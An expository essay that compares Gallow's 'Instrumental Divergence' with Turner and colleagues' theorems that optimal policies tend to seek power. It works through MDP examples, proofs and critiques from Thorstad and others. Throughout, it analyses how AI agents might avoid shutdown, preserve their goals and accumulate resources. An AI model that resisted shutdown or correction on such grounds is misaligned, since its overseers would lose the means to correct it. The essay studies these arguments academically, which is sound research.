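# Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" and Turner's power-seeking theorems

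## The question both papers ask

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals (things they want for their own sake) are likely to pursue the same means to those goals, such as survival, resources or power. Researchers who worry about advanced AI rely on the thesis because, if it is true, they can predict something about a very capable AI's behaviour without knowing its final goals. The prediction is unwelcome because an AI that protects its own survival and gathers resources may well come into conflict with people.

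Most arguments for the thesis have been informal. Two papers treat it mathematically, and their main results seem to conflict. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagined a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires, found three biases in its choices, and called the thesis "mostly false".

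Alex Turner wrote the earlier paper with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli. A first version appeared on the preprint server arXiv in 2019, and NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published the paper in 2021. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow wrote his paper on a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, while he was a senior research fellow at the Australian Catholic University's Dianoia Institute of Philosophy. It first appeared on 14 June 2023 as *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue the right goals. The journal *Philosophical Studies* published the final version in 2024 as "Instrumental Divergence".

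### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. For example, a highly intelligent machine might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Orthogonality alone makes a future AI's behaviour hard to predict, and Bostrom offered convergence as one way to make it more predictable.

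Bostrom's claim is roughly that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because, for a wide range of final goals and situations, attaining them would make the agent's goal more likely to come about. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

If an agent's goal concerns the future, then in many scenarios the agent could help achieve it later if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own life. It has a similar reason to preserve its goals, because if they change tomorrow, it will stop working towards the ones it has today. Bostrom thought this second motive was in a sense more fundamental than survival, because software that can copy itself has little need to protect any particular copy. He also allowed exceptions, since an agent might, for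 instance, change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

Bostrom's list does not include power. Later writers added it, and it is now central to the debate, partly because most of Bostrom's entries look like ways of getting it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) writes that resources, information and cognitive enhancement all increase an agent's power to achieve its goals, and that a dead agent has no such power.

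As Gallow reports it, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* saw in the two theses together the outlines of an argument that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of π would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats, and humans might be both a resource and a threat. Gallow mainly wants to know whether any version of the instrumental convergence thesis is both true and strong enough to support this argument.

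### Useful to have, rational to pursue

In his formulation, Bostrom infers what agents will probably do from what would help an agent, joining the two with the word "implying". Gallow separates the claim about usefulness, that power, technology and resources would probably be valuable for the agent to have, from the claim about pursuit, that it will probably be rational for the agent to go after them. He reserves the name "instrumental convergence thesis" for the claim about pursuit.

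Gallow uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he would probably fail anyway. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the pursuit would require, the risks and the other things the agent could be doing, none of which affect how good the thing would be to have. Only a claim about what an agent will pursue predicts behaviour, so an argument that catastrophe is likely has to rest on that claim rather than on one about what would be useful to the agent. Gallow complains that informal discussions slide between the two claims, often by using the phrase "will be incentivised", which can mean either.

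In conversation, people have objected to Gallow that a superintelligence could get resources and technology at far lower cost than humans can, so it would be more willing to pursue them. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires, which orthogonality rules out. Costs seem to me only partly independent of the agent's desires.

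His answer addresses costs but leaves out the chance of failure, which he says also matters. A more capable agent fails less often at what it attempts, whatever it wants.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adopts the same distinction and adds that agents may not pursue what would be useful to them because they have several goals at once. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He then distinguishes a further claim about degree, that agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An agent might seek some power, as most people do, without going nearly that far.

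Gallow distinguishes usefulness from pursuit, and Turner and colleagues prove results about both. Their result about how valuable it is to be in a given state concerns usefulness, and their result about which actions are optimal concerns pursuit. The billionaire example does not affect the result about actions, because an optimal action is by definition the best one given every cost and alternative in the model.

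### One robot in two models

A small example shows how each paper describes a decision. A robot stands in a corridor. It can switch itself off, or it can walk into a hall and then enter either a red room or a blue room, where it must stay for good.

Turner and colleagues would describe this as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has states (here the corridor, the hall, "off" and the two rooms), actions, and probabilities for which state comes next, which depend only on the present state and action. "Off" and the two rooms are terminal states, which the robot can never leave. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the robot collects that number at every time step it spends there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy does at least as well as any other under the given reward function. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so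 that a reward r that arrives after t steps counts as γᵗ × r.

Suppose the corridor and the hall carry a reward of 0, "off" 0.95, the red room 1 and the blue room 0.2, and let γ be 0.9. If the robot switches off immediately, it collects 0.95 at every step from the next one onwards, for a discounted total of 0.95 × γ/(1 − γ) = 8.55. If it heads for the red room, it collects 1 at every step but starts one step later, for a total of γ²/(1 − γ) = 8.1. The optimal policy is therefore to switch off, even though the red room has the highest reward, because discounting the extra step outweighs the difference in reward. With γ at 0.99, the totals become 94.05 and 98.01, so heading for the red room is optimal. The two totals are equal at γ = 0.95. An average-optimal agent maximises its long-run average reward, which the one-step delay doesn't affect, so it goes to the red room.

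Gallow's model has no clock and no running total. He starts from worlds, where a world is a complete way things might turn out, for all the agent knows. A desire function D gives each world a number, higher the better that world satisfies the agent's desires. The agent may be unsure which world an act will bring about, so it ranks acts by expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

The sum runs over all worlds W, and P_A(W) is the probability the agent gives to W supposing it performs act A. Suppose the hall is dark, and a robot that walks on has a 0.7 probability of ending up in the red room and 0.3 of ending up in the blue room. With the same utilities as before, walking on has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. Switching off has 0.95, so the robot switches off, this time because of the risk.

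Gallow's way of scoring allows an agent a wider range of desires than the MDP's does. In an MDP, the score of a history is a discounted sum of the rewards along it. Gallow's D can depend on the history in any way. Tarsney counts both the discounted sum and the assumptions about the environment as limitations of the MDP theorems, because results that depend on particular kinds of goals or situations can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of both.

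Both papers assume that the robot's rewards or desires are unknown and ask what can still be said about its choice. Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards among the states and compare how many of the resulting reward functions favour each option. Gallow puts a probability distribution over desire functions and asks whether the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a given act from a menu of n. He points out that this condition is easy to meet. With ten acts on the menu, an 11% chance of choosing the act is enough.

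### What Gallow grants

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence will have desires and that, without careful planning, we should treat those desires as a random draw from the space of all possible desires. He considers it fair to doubt both premises. Plenty of technology does its job without wanting anything, and he sees no obvious reason why smarter technology must be different. Training an AI for a task might also make it more likely to want to do that task. His findings are therefore about ideally rational agents with random desires, and they provide little evidence either way for someone who expects training to produce a particular kind of desire.

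Gallow makes no similar assumption about the decisions such an agent will face, because he knows of a natural way to spread probabilities over desires but not over all possible decisions. So he tries to prove results that hold in every decision, and where he cannot, he works through particular cases.

One commenter on *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]* objected that none of its models contained an action resembling the means on Bostrom's list, such as improving technology. Gallow replied that he wanted results about every model rather than any particular one. That describes his method fairly, but the commenter has a point, because a theorem about any two acts A and B doesn't identify either act as the one that gains power. Drawing a conclusion about power from the theorem requires saying what gaining power looks like in a decision, and Gallow concedes that interpreting some of his results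 takes substantive assumptions about the decisions a superintelligence is likely to face.

### What Gallow says about Turner

Gallow makes few explicit remarks about Turner and colleagues. In the main text, he names them and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith among those who suggest that power is a convergent instrumental value.

Gallow then objects to how some writers define "power". He says they stipulate that it means having more available options, and a footnote cites Turner and colleagues and an earlier formal paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. He doubts that power in this sense is always useful. Choosing among more options takes more deliberation, and a person can reasonably prefer a curated list. Having more options than others may also cause resentment.

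This description of Turner's paper is a little off. Thorstad's detailed account of the model shows that it measures power as the value an agent can expect to attain from a state, averaged over the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues prove, under certain conditions, that more options bring more power in this sense, rather than stipulate it. The effort of deliberation also doesn't arise inside an MDP, where finding the optimal policy takes no effort and the agent can always ignore an extra option. Gallow's objection is better read as a doubt about how closely an MDP resembles real choices, and that doubt has some force.

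Gallow's remaining remark, also in a footnote, matters more for the mathematics. He writes that many formal investigations begin by assuming that the agent faces a small-world decision, and he again cites both papers. A decision is small-world if two different acts could result in the same world. Suppose a second corridor also leads to the red room. If "the robot is in the red room" counts as one world whichever way the robot came, the decision is small-world. If the two routes lead to different worlds, the robot may prefer one route for its own sake, and the decision is grand-world. Gallow thinks grand-world decisions are the right ones to study. An AI that loves calculating π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms, and a model should not rule that out in advance.

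Both footnotes were already in the 2023 draft. Gallow does not restate Turner's theorems, compare the two results theorem by theorem, or say which steps in Turner's theorems would fail under his assumptions. Most claims about how the two results fit together are therefore reconstructions from the two sets of proofs and should not be attributed to Gallow.

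## How Turner's theorems work

Turner and colleagues start with an environment that has fixed states, actions and transition probabilities but no reward function. They describe everything the agent could do there before they introduce rewards.

### Options as visit distributions

Each policy has a visit distribution, a list showing how much time the agent would spend in each state, with later steps counting for less. The entry for a state x is

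f(x) = Σ γᵗ × Pr(the agent is in x at step t)

where the sum runs over all steps t, starting from 0. If the robot in the corridor switches itself off, the entries are 1 for the corridor and γ/(1 − γ) for "off". If it goes to the red room, they are 1 for the corridor, γ for the hall and γ²/(1 − γ) for the red room. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding up gives the policy's value, which is the discounted total used earlier.

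The set of visit distributions available from a state represents the agent's options there. The robot has three options in the corridor and one once it is off. The theorems can ignore options that are never the single best choice under any reward function. For example, if an agent could stay in either of two states, alternating between them never beats staying in the better one.

### Counting by swapping

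For an average-optimal robot, only the final state matters. Suppose "off", the red room and the blue room have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Off | Red | Blue | The robot ends up in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | red |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | red |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | blue |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | blue |

The robot avoids shutdown in four of the six rows. A proof doesn't need the full list, though. If we swap the rewards of "off" and the red room in any row where the robot switches off, the red room has the highest reward, so the robot goes there instead. Two different rows never turn into the same row, because repeating the swap undoes it. So there are at least as many rows where the robot avoids shutdown as rows where it switches off.

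The corridor and the hall have rewards too, but these don't affect what an average-optimal robot does. Five distinct rewards can be arranged in 120 ways, and the robot avoids shutdown in 80 of them.

To generalise this, Turner and colleagues say that one set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. For example, the options of going to the red or blue room contain a copy of switching off, as long as only the final state matters. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by rearranging its rewards among the states. One set of options beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first set as favour the second. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the orbit's members. They define "most" in the same way for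 probability distributions over reward functions, which covers an observer who is unsure of the agent's rewards.

This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one because an even split is enough. An orbit made up entirely of ties also counts, such as the orbit of a reward function that gives every state the same reward. But it is also stronger, because it has to hold in every orbit, whatever the reward values are. It gives every member of an orbit equal weight, though the paper concedes in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice.

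At discount rates below 1, a copy has to match the timing as well as the destination. In the earlier example where γ is 0.9, the robot switches off even though the red room has the higher reward. Swapping the two rewards only makes switching off more attractive, so it doesn't reverse the choice. If powering down took an extra step, the two routes would match in timing and the argument would work at every discount rate.

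### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their formula for the POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward in s, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

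Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In a terminal state, the agent receives the same reward forever, so the state's POWER is 1/2. If the agent can either stay in a state or move to a second one and stay there, it gets the better of two draws, so the first state's POWER is 2/3. The robot's hall also has a POWER of 2/3 because it leads to two rooms. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average, so walking into the hall seeks more POWER than switching off.

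These values depend on the distribution. If the agent is certain to have a reward function that rewards only "off", then "off" has as much POWER as any state can have. The general result therefore again holds only for most distributions. Under those distributions, a state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER as the other state.

POWER also credits the agent with anything that some policy could achieve. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person who doesn't know which ticket will win has the power to win. An appendix to the paper gives a variant that instead uses the best policy the agent knows about.

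### The main results

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and b, that are available in the same state. Suppose the agent's options after a contain a copy of its options after b. Two conclusions follow, each with a further condition:

- If the agent can't get back to the starting state after b, then a leads to at least as much POWER as b under most distributions.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) in the starting state, then most reward functions favour a over b as the optimal action.

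Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. If *a* also offers an extra option that would be uniquely best under some reward function, the reverse claims are false, so *a* is strictly favored in at least one orbit. The proposition applies, for example, to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase immediately would reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies tend not to do so.

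Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have the exact symmetries this proposition requires. Theorem 6.13 applies more widely because it concerns average-optimal policies, for which it doesn't matter how long the agent takes to reach the states where it ends up. The theorem compares sets of long-run patterns, where a pattern is the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. If one set contains a copy of another, and no other pattern worth choosing shares a state with either set, then most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set.

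Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state. If there are at least two states where the agent could settle permanently, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it average-optimal to end up somewhere else. If there are at least three, the reverse claim is false. For an ordinary spot, such as the centre of a room, this means only that a robot will tend not to stay there, though it may still pass through. Shutdown is different because it is a terminal state, so an agent can end up elsewhere only if it never enters shutdown. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

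"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but discarding its score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final position. Going left means dying immediately, while the other directions lead to thousands of other long-run outcomes, so most reward functions make it average-optimal not to go left. The size of this majority depends partly on how you describe the game. Each final screen is a separate state with its own reward, so dying later in a different position counts as a different outcome.

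Results like these often can't rank two sets of options, because the copy relation doesn't hold between them. Tarsney argues more broadly that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so we can't use convergence on power to predict the agent's choice. He expects such results to be more useful when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Why the optimal action may not seek POWER

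POWER is an average of optimal values, but this definition does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Appendix B of the paper gives a counterexample, a small environment in which going north leads to more POWER than going north-east but is less likely to be optimal.

The following layout gives the same numbers. North leads to state A and north-east to state B. In A the agent can stay for good or move on to B, and from B it can go to either of two terminal states. The agent can therefore settle in three places from A and in two from B. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, A has a POWER of 3/4 and B a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal only if A has the highest reward of the three places, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise the agent reaches the best place sooner by going straight to B.

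When two actions lead to entirely separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other, the action with the larger set tends both to seek POWER and to be average-optimal. Turner and colleagues think such cases are fairly common in environments with irreversible actions.

### Stronger majorities and weaker agents

The 2021 theorems guarantee only that at least as many members of the orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that more swaps guarantee a larger majority. In the table above, each of the two rows that choose shutdown has two swaps that reverse the choice, one with the red room and one with the blue. Together, these swaps produce the four rows that avoid shutdown. In general, if n swaps each reverse the choice and never produce the same result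 twice, at least n times as many members of the orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

The 2021 paper's main example is a toy environment where the agent can settle in shutdown or in any of three other states. The earlier proof showed that avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least half of the reward functions in every orbit. With three swaps, Turner and Tadepalli raise this to at least three-quarters. They speculate that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately average-optimal.

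Their second advance is to drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. The argument needs only a decision procedure that is "retargetable", meaning that rearranging its goals can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. Retargetable procedures include minimising utility, choosing better outcomes with higher probability, taking the best of a few random candidates, and satisficing, which means choosing at random among all outcomes above some threshold.

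This result is stronger evidence of power-seeking in some cases than in others. In one example, Pac-Man can die or reach either of two pieces of fruit, and these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 is certain to survive under two of the six orders and has an even chance under the other four. The theorem holds because no order makes death more likely than survival, though most orders produce a tie. An agent that ignores its goals and picks one of the three outcomes at random also satisfies the theorem's condition, because it survives two times out of three, but "seeking" overstates what it does.

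Turner and Tadepalli also consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They suppose the reward is a weighted count of the items the player holds at the end. The first room contains only a key. If the key has the highest weight, swapping its weight with any other item's gives the player a reason to leave the room. So if the weights are positive, at least three-quarters of the ways to arrange them among the items favour leaving.

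The theorem doesn't apply to DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for Atari games, because DQN never reaches the first key, and no choice of reward weights could make it leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

### From the theorems to real AI systems

None of the 2021 proofs involves a second agent or a stock of resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They add that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also note that real tasks often hide part of the state from the agent and that trained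 policies are rarely optimal.

Thorstad thinks this gap is too wide for the theorems to support an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. In that argument, shutdown avoidance explains why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them. It doesn't explain why an AI would try, since an agent could seek POWER for some other purpose, such as saving the whales.

This is right as a reading of the theorems, and the authors concede much of it by using the word "conjecture". But shutdown avoidance would still matter by itself, because if an AI resists being switched off, its operators have lost an important way of correcting it.

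Another difficulty is that reward functions may not describe the goals of trained agents. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a signal that adjusts the agent during training, and the agent need not end up pursuing the reward itself. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely for an agent's goals.

Turner has since criticised the 2021 paper for treating reward as what an agent optimises, and now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment. Turner thinks the 2022 paper makes the same mistake to a lesser degree and is more likely to apply to realistic agents. Turner still finds the theorems interesting, but as results about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan. The proofs still hold, but on this view the numbers assigned to states should represent those goals rather than reward.

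Even if those numbers represent an agent's real goals, training doesn't pick goals by shuffling the numbers. Thorstad imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doubts that he could easily have had those two values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him much more likely to become a criminal.

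Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find a member of the orbit that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies, in effect, that an intelligent agent with imperfect but reasonable training would learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. The reply assumes an agent that learns what people value will come to value it too.

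The most direct attempt to bring training into the mathematics is Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which predates Thorstad's paper. They consider every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal, and call this set the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both compatible with what the agent learned to do.

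They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down, and from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. Training gave no information about the rewards of these new states, so swapping those rewards always produces another compatible goal. In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose shutdown is optimal, and γ is high enough that the discounted number of visits to one of those other states is more than 1. If that state's reward is swapped with the reward for shutdown, shutdown is no longer optimal. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

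This answers the objection that training rules out most goals. Even if it may well do so, the remaining goals can still disagree about states the agent has never seen. But this doesn't show that the remaining goals are equally likely, which is central to Thorstad's objection. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of them at random, so the reward of a new state needn't be related to the rewards of similar states seen in training. A real agent that learned to accept shutdown in training might well accept it in a new situation too. Krakovna and Kramar list both the random choice and the complete break from the training states among the assumptions they would like later work to relax.

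## What Gallow proves about random desires

Gallow proves five propositions about one-off decisions, in which the agent acts only once. He then extends them, less formally, to decisions with several steps.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

In a small-world decision, two acts could result in the same world. Gallow illustrates this with a case he calls Certain and Uncertain Acts. For each world, the agent has an act that is sure to bring it about. The agent also has one uncertain act, which might bring about any of the worlds.

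Suppose there are three worlds, with desirabilities of 10, 6 and 2, and the uncertain act gives each an equal chance. Its expected utility is 6, while the best of the certain acts has 10. No desires make the uncertain act better than all the certain ones, because an average can't exceed the highest number in it. If the agent likes all the worlds equally, the uncertain act ties with the others.

In a grand-world version of a decision, getting a prize by choosing it and getting the same prize by luck happen in different worlds. An agent that enjoys not knowing what comes next could prefer the worlds where it gets the prize by luck, and so prefer the uncertain act. Gallow thinks real agents face grand-world decisions because a complete account of how things turn out includes what the agent did.

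Proposition 1 holds in both kinds of decision. If two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desire functions favour the first act and infinitely many favour the second. We can build one that favours act A over act B by finding a set of worlds that A makes more probable than B does, and having the agent like those worlds more than the rest.

Proposition 2 holds only in grand-world decisions. For any act, infinitely many desire functions make it better than every alternative. An agent has such desires if it likes the worlds in which it performs that act more than all the others.

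These results guarantee that any supposedly convergent means has exceptions. For example, an AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first. But the instrumental convergence thesis is about what agents are likely to do, so Gallow treats the first two propositions as preliminary.

### Drawing desires at random

A claim about likelihood needs a probability distribution over desires, which informal arguments for convergence often leave out. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, we can't infer that an agent with several goals will probably pursue survival unless we assume something about what those goals are and how much weight each has. Gallow's desire function scores complete worlds, so it combines everything the agent cares about, and he states his assumptions about it.

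He calls desires "sampled randomly" if they meet three main conditions:

- Every world has the same expected desirability, μ.
- Each world's desirability is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
- The desirabilities are independent, so learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

The distributions must also be continuous, which makes exact ties between worlds vanishingly unlikely. They can still differ from world to world. One world's desirability might almost always be close to μ, while another's is usually far above or below it. Desires are "sampled normally" if the desirabilities are drawn independently from the same normal distribution (a bell curve).

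Gallow defends these conditions by appealing to the orthogonality thesis. If we can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence, our probabilities shouldn't favour some goals over others. In an online exchange about the draft, Gallow called this the most natural distribution he could come up with, and asked anyone who rejected it to say which distribution the thesis requires instead. Critics mostly object to independence, since an agent would usually value similar worlds similarly.

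### Any two acts are evenly matched

Gallow proves in Proposition 3 that an agent with randomly sampled desires is exactly as likely to prefer any act A to another act B as to prefer B to A, however complicated the decision and whatever the acts do. This holds in small-world decisions too.

To see why, measure every desirability as a distance from μ, and write d(W) for D(W) − μ. The difference between the two expected utilities is

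EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ [P_A(W) − P_B(W)] × d(W)

Reversing the agent's desires moves every world to the opposite side of μ at the same distance, so a world 3 points above μ moves to 3 points below it. The difference keeps its size but changes its sign, so an agent that preferred A now prefers B. By symmetry and independence, the reversed desires are exactly as likely as the original ones, so every desire function that favours A has an equally likely counterpart that favours B.

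The robot in the dark hall is an example, if we treat its decision as a one-off choice between switching off and walking on. Its desirabilities were 0.95 for "off", 1 for the red room and 0.2 for the blue room, and walking on had a 0.7 chance of leading to the red room. Switching off won by 0.95 to 0.76. If μ is 0.5, the reversed desirabilities are 0.05, 0 and 0.8. Walking on now wins by 0.24 to 0.05, the same margin of 0.19.

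Gallow's own proof uses characteristic functions, a standard tool for studying sums of random quantities, but relies on the same symmetry. Turner's proofs also pair up the agent's possible goals, but by swapping rewards between states. Reversing all the desires at once never favours either of two acts, but swapping rewards can favour the larger of two sets of options.

Proposition 3 also implies that in a one-off decision, however long the menu, no act has more than a 50% chance of being best, provided at least one other act has different expected consequences. To be best, an act has to beat every rival, including that one, which it beats only half the time.

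### Leaving less to chance

According to Proposition 4, if desires are sampled normally and the decision is grand-world, an act is more likely to be best the less it leaves to chance.

Gallow measures this by the magnitude of an act's probabilities:

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

An act with a certain outcome has a magnitude of 1. An act whose probability is spread evenly over four worlds has a magnitude of √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2. If σ is the standard deviation of each world's desirability, the standard deviation of the act's expected utility is σ × ‖P_A‖. An uncertain act's expected utility tends to stay closer to the mean, μ, because it averages over several worlds, and good and bad worlds partly cancel out. Extreme expected utilities are more common for an act with a certain outcome, and an act usually needs a high expected utility to exceed several alternatives.

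Suppose the agent can choose between one act with a certain outcome and two acts that are each spread evenly over four worlds of their own. Set μ to 0 and σ to 1. If the certain act has an expected utility of x, each rival falls below it with probability Φ(2x), where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution is less than z. The factor of 2 appears because the rivals have half the spread. Averaging over all values of x gives

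P(the certain act is best) = ∫ φ(x) × Φ(2x)² dx ≈ 0.398

where φ is the standard normal density. The two rivals share the remaining probability equally:

| Act | Magnitude | Best | In the middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain outcome | 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| First uncertain act | 1/2 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Second uncertain act | 1/2 | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The act with a certain outcome is the most likely to be best and also the most likely to be worst. Its advantage in the probability of being best is modest, and it wouldn't grow much if the other acts' outcomes became far more uncertain, because that probability can't exceed 50%.

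The result also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we split the "certain" outcome into 16 equally likely worlds that differ in some detail, its magnitude falls to 1/4 and its chance of being best drops to about 28%, because the agent's attitudes to those 16 worlds are independent, however small the detail.

Proposition 5 shows that if desires are sampled randomly, each of the n acts in a grand-world decision is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. An act has a probability of 1/2 of being better than any one alternative. If it is better than one, its expected utility is more likely to be high, which can only raise its probability of being better than the next. Its probability of being better than all n − 1 alternatives is therefore at least (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. An act whose expected utility is almost always close to μ can come near this minimum, because it is best only if every alternative's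 expected utility falls below μ.

The minimum is 25% with three acts, 12.5% with four and only about 0.2% with ten, so the guarantee soon becomes very weak. Small-world decisions have no such guarantee. In Certain and Uncertain Acts, the uncertain act has no chance of being the single best option.

None of this matches Bostrom's list very well. Gallow sees no general reason why gathering resources or improving technology would leave less to chance. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, because the agent can't yet predict what it would choose once it is smarter. If the agent is new and disruptive, its survival may make the future less predictable than its death would.

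### Decisions with several steps

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices. A resolute agent picks the best contingency plan at the start and sticks to it, even if breaking the plan would later have a higher expected utility. A sophisticated agent works backwards, predicting what it will want to do at later steps and choosing its first step accordingly. The orthodox view is that rational agents are sophisticated. An agent that can bind its future self, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, behaves like a resolute one. For resolute agents, a series of choices reduces to one choice among plans, so Propositions 3 to 5 apply to the plans directly. Sophisticated agents need separate treatment, which Gallow introduces with a decision about whether to keep one's desires.

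The agent can keep its present desires and then choose between two outcomes, a and b. Or it can adopt new desires, which will make it choose a. There are four worlds:

- It keeps its desires and gets a.
- It keeps its desires and gets b.
- It changes its desires and gets a.
- It changes its desires and gets b.

The agent can't reach the last world, because it would choose a if its desires changed. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever of the first two worlds it likes more, so it compares the better of those two with the third. If all three desirabilities come from the same distribution, each is the highest with probability 1/3, so the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

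Gallow says only that the probability is more than 50%, because the three distributions can differ under random sampling. In that case, Propositions 3 and 5 together imply that it is between 50% and 75%.

This is a grand-world decision, so the agent may like or dislike changing its desires for its own sake. If it cares only about whether it gets a or b, changing its desires is never better than keeping them. Half the time it prefers b and has a reason to keep its desires, and the other half it prefers a and is indifferent.

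The bias arises because an agent whose desires had changed would act on the new ones. If the agent would carry out its original plan even after the change, it could reach all four worlds. With identical distributions, it would then keep its desires only half the time.

The bias has exceptions for sophisticated agents too. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to press a button as often as possible, but each press changes that goal. He still expects the bias to appear in many other decisions.

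The same comparison produces a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose a sophisticated agent can either settle for one world now or keep k other worlds available and pick its favourite later. If the desirabilities are identically distributed, settling is best with probability 1/(k + 1). A resolute agent has a similar bias, in its case because more contingency plans begin with the act that leaves more choices.

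These biases can conflict. In the online exchange, Gallow noted that an early move that gains power may belong to many plans, which favours it, but that those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He had "no idea" which effect would be stronger in the example discussed, where an agent could improve its technology or gather resources before using them.

### Does rationality require keeping one's goals?

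Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the usual argument that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

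Suppose an agent wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless it presses a button on the first day. That day it paints, as its goal requires, but doesn't press the button. On the second day it stops painting, but by then it no longer has the goal. According to the timing argument, the agent has not been irrational at any point.

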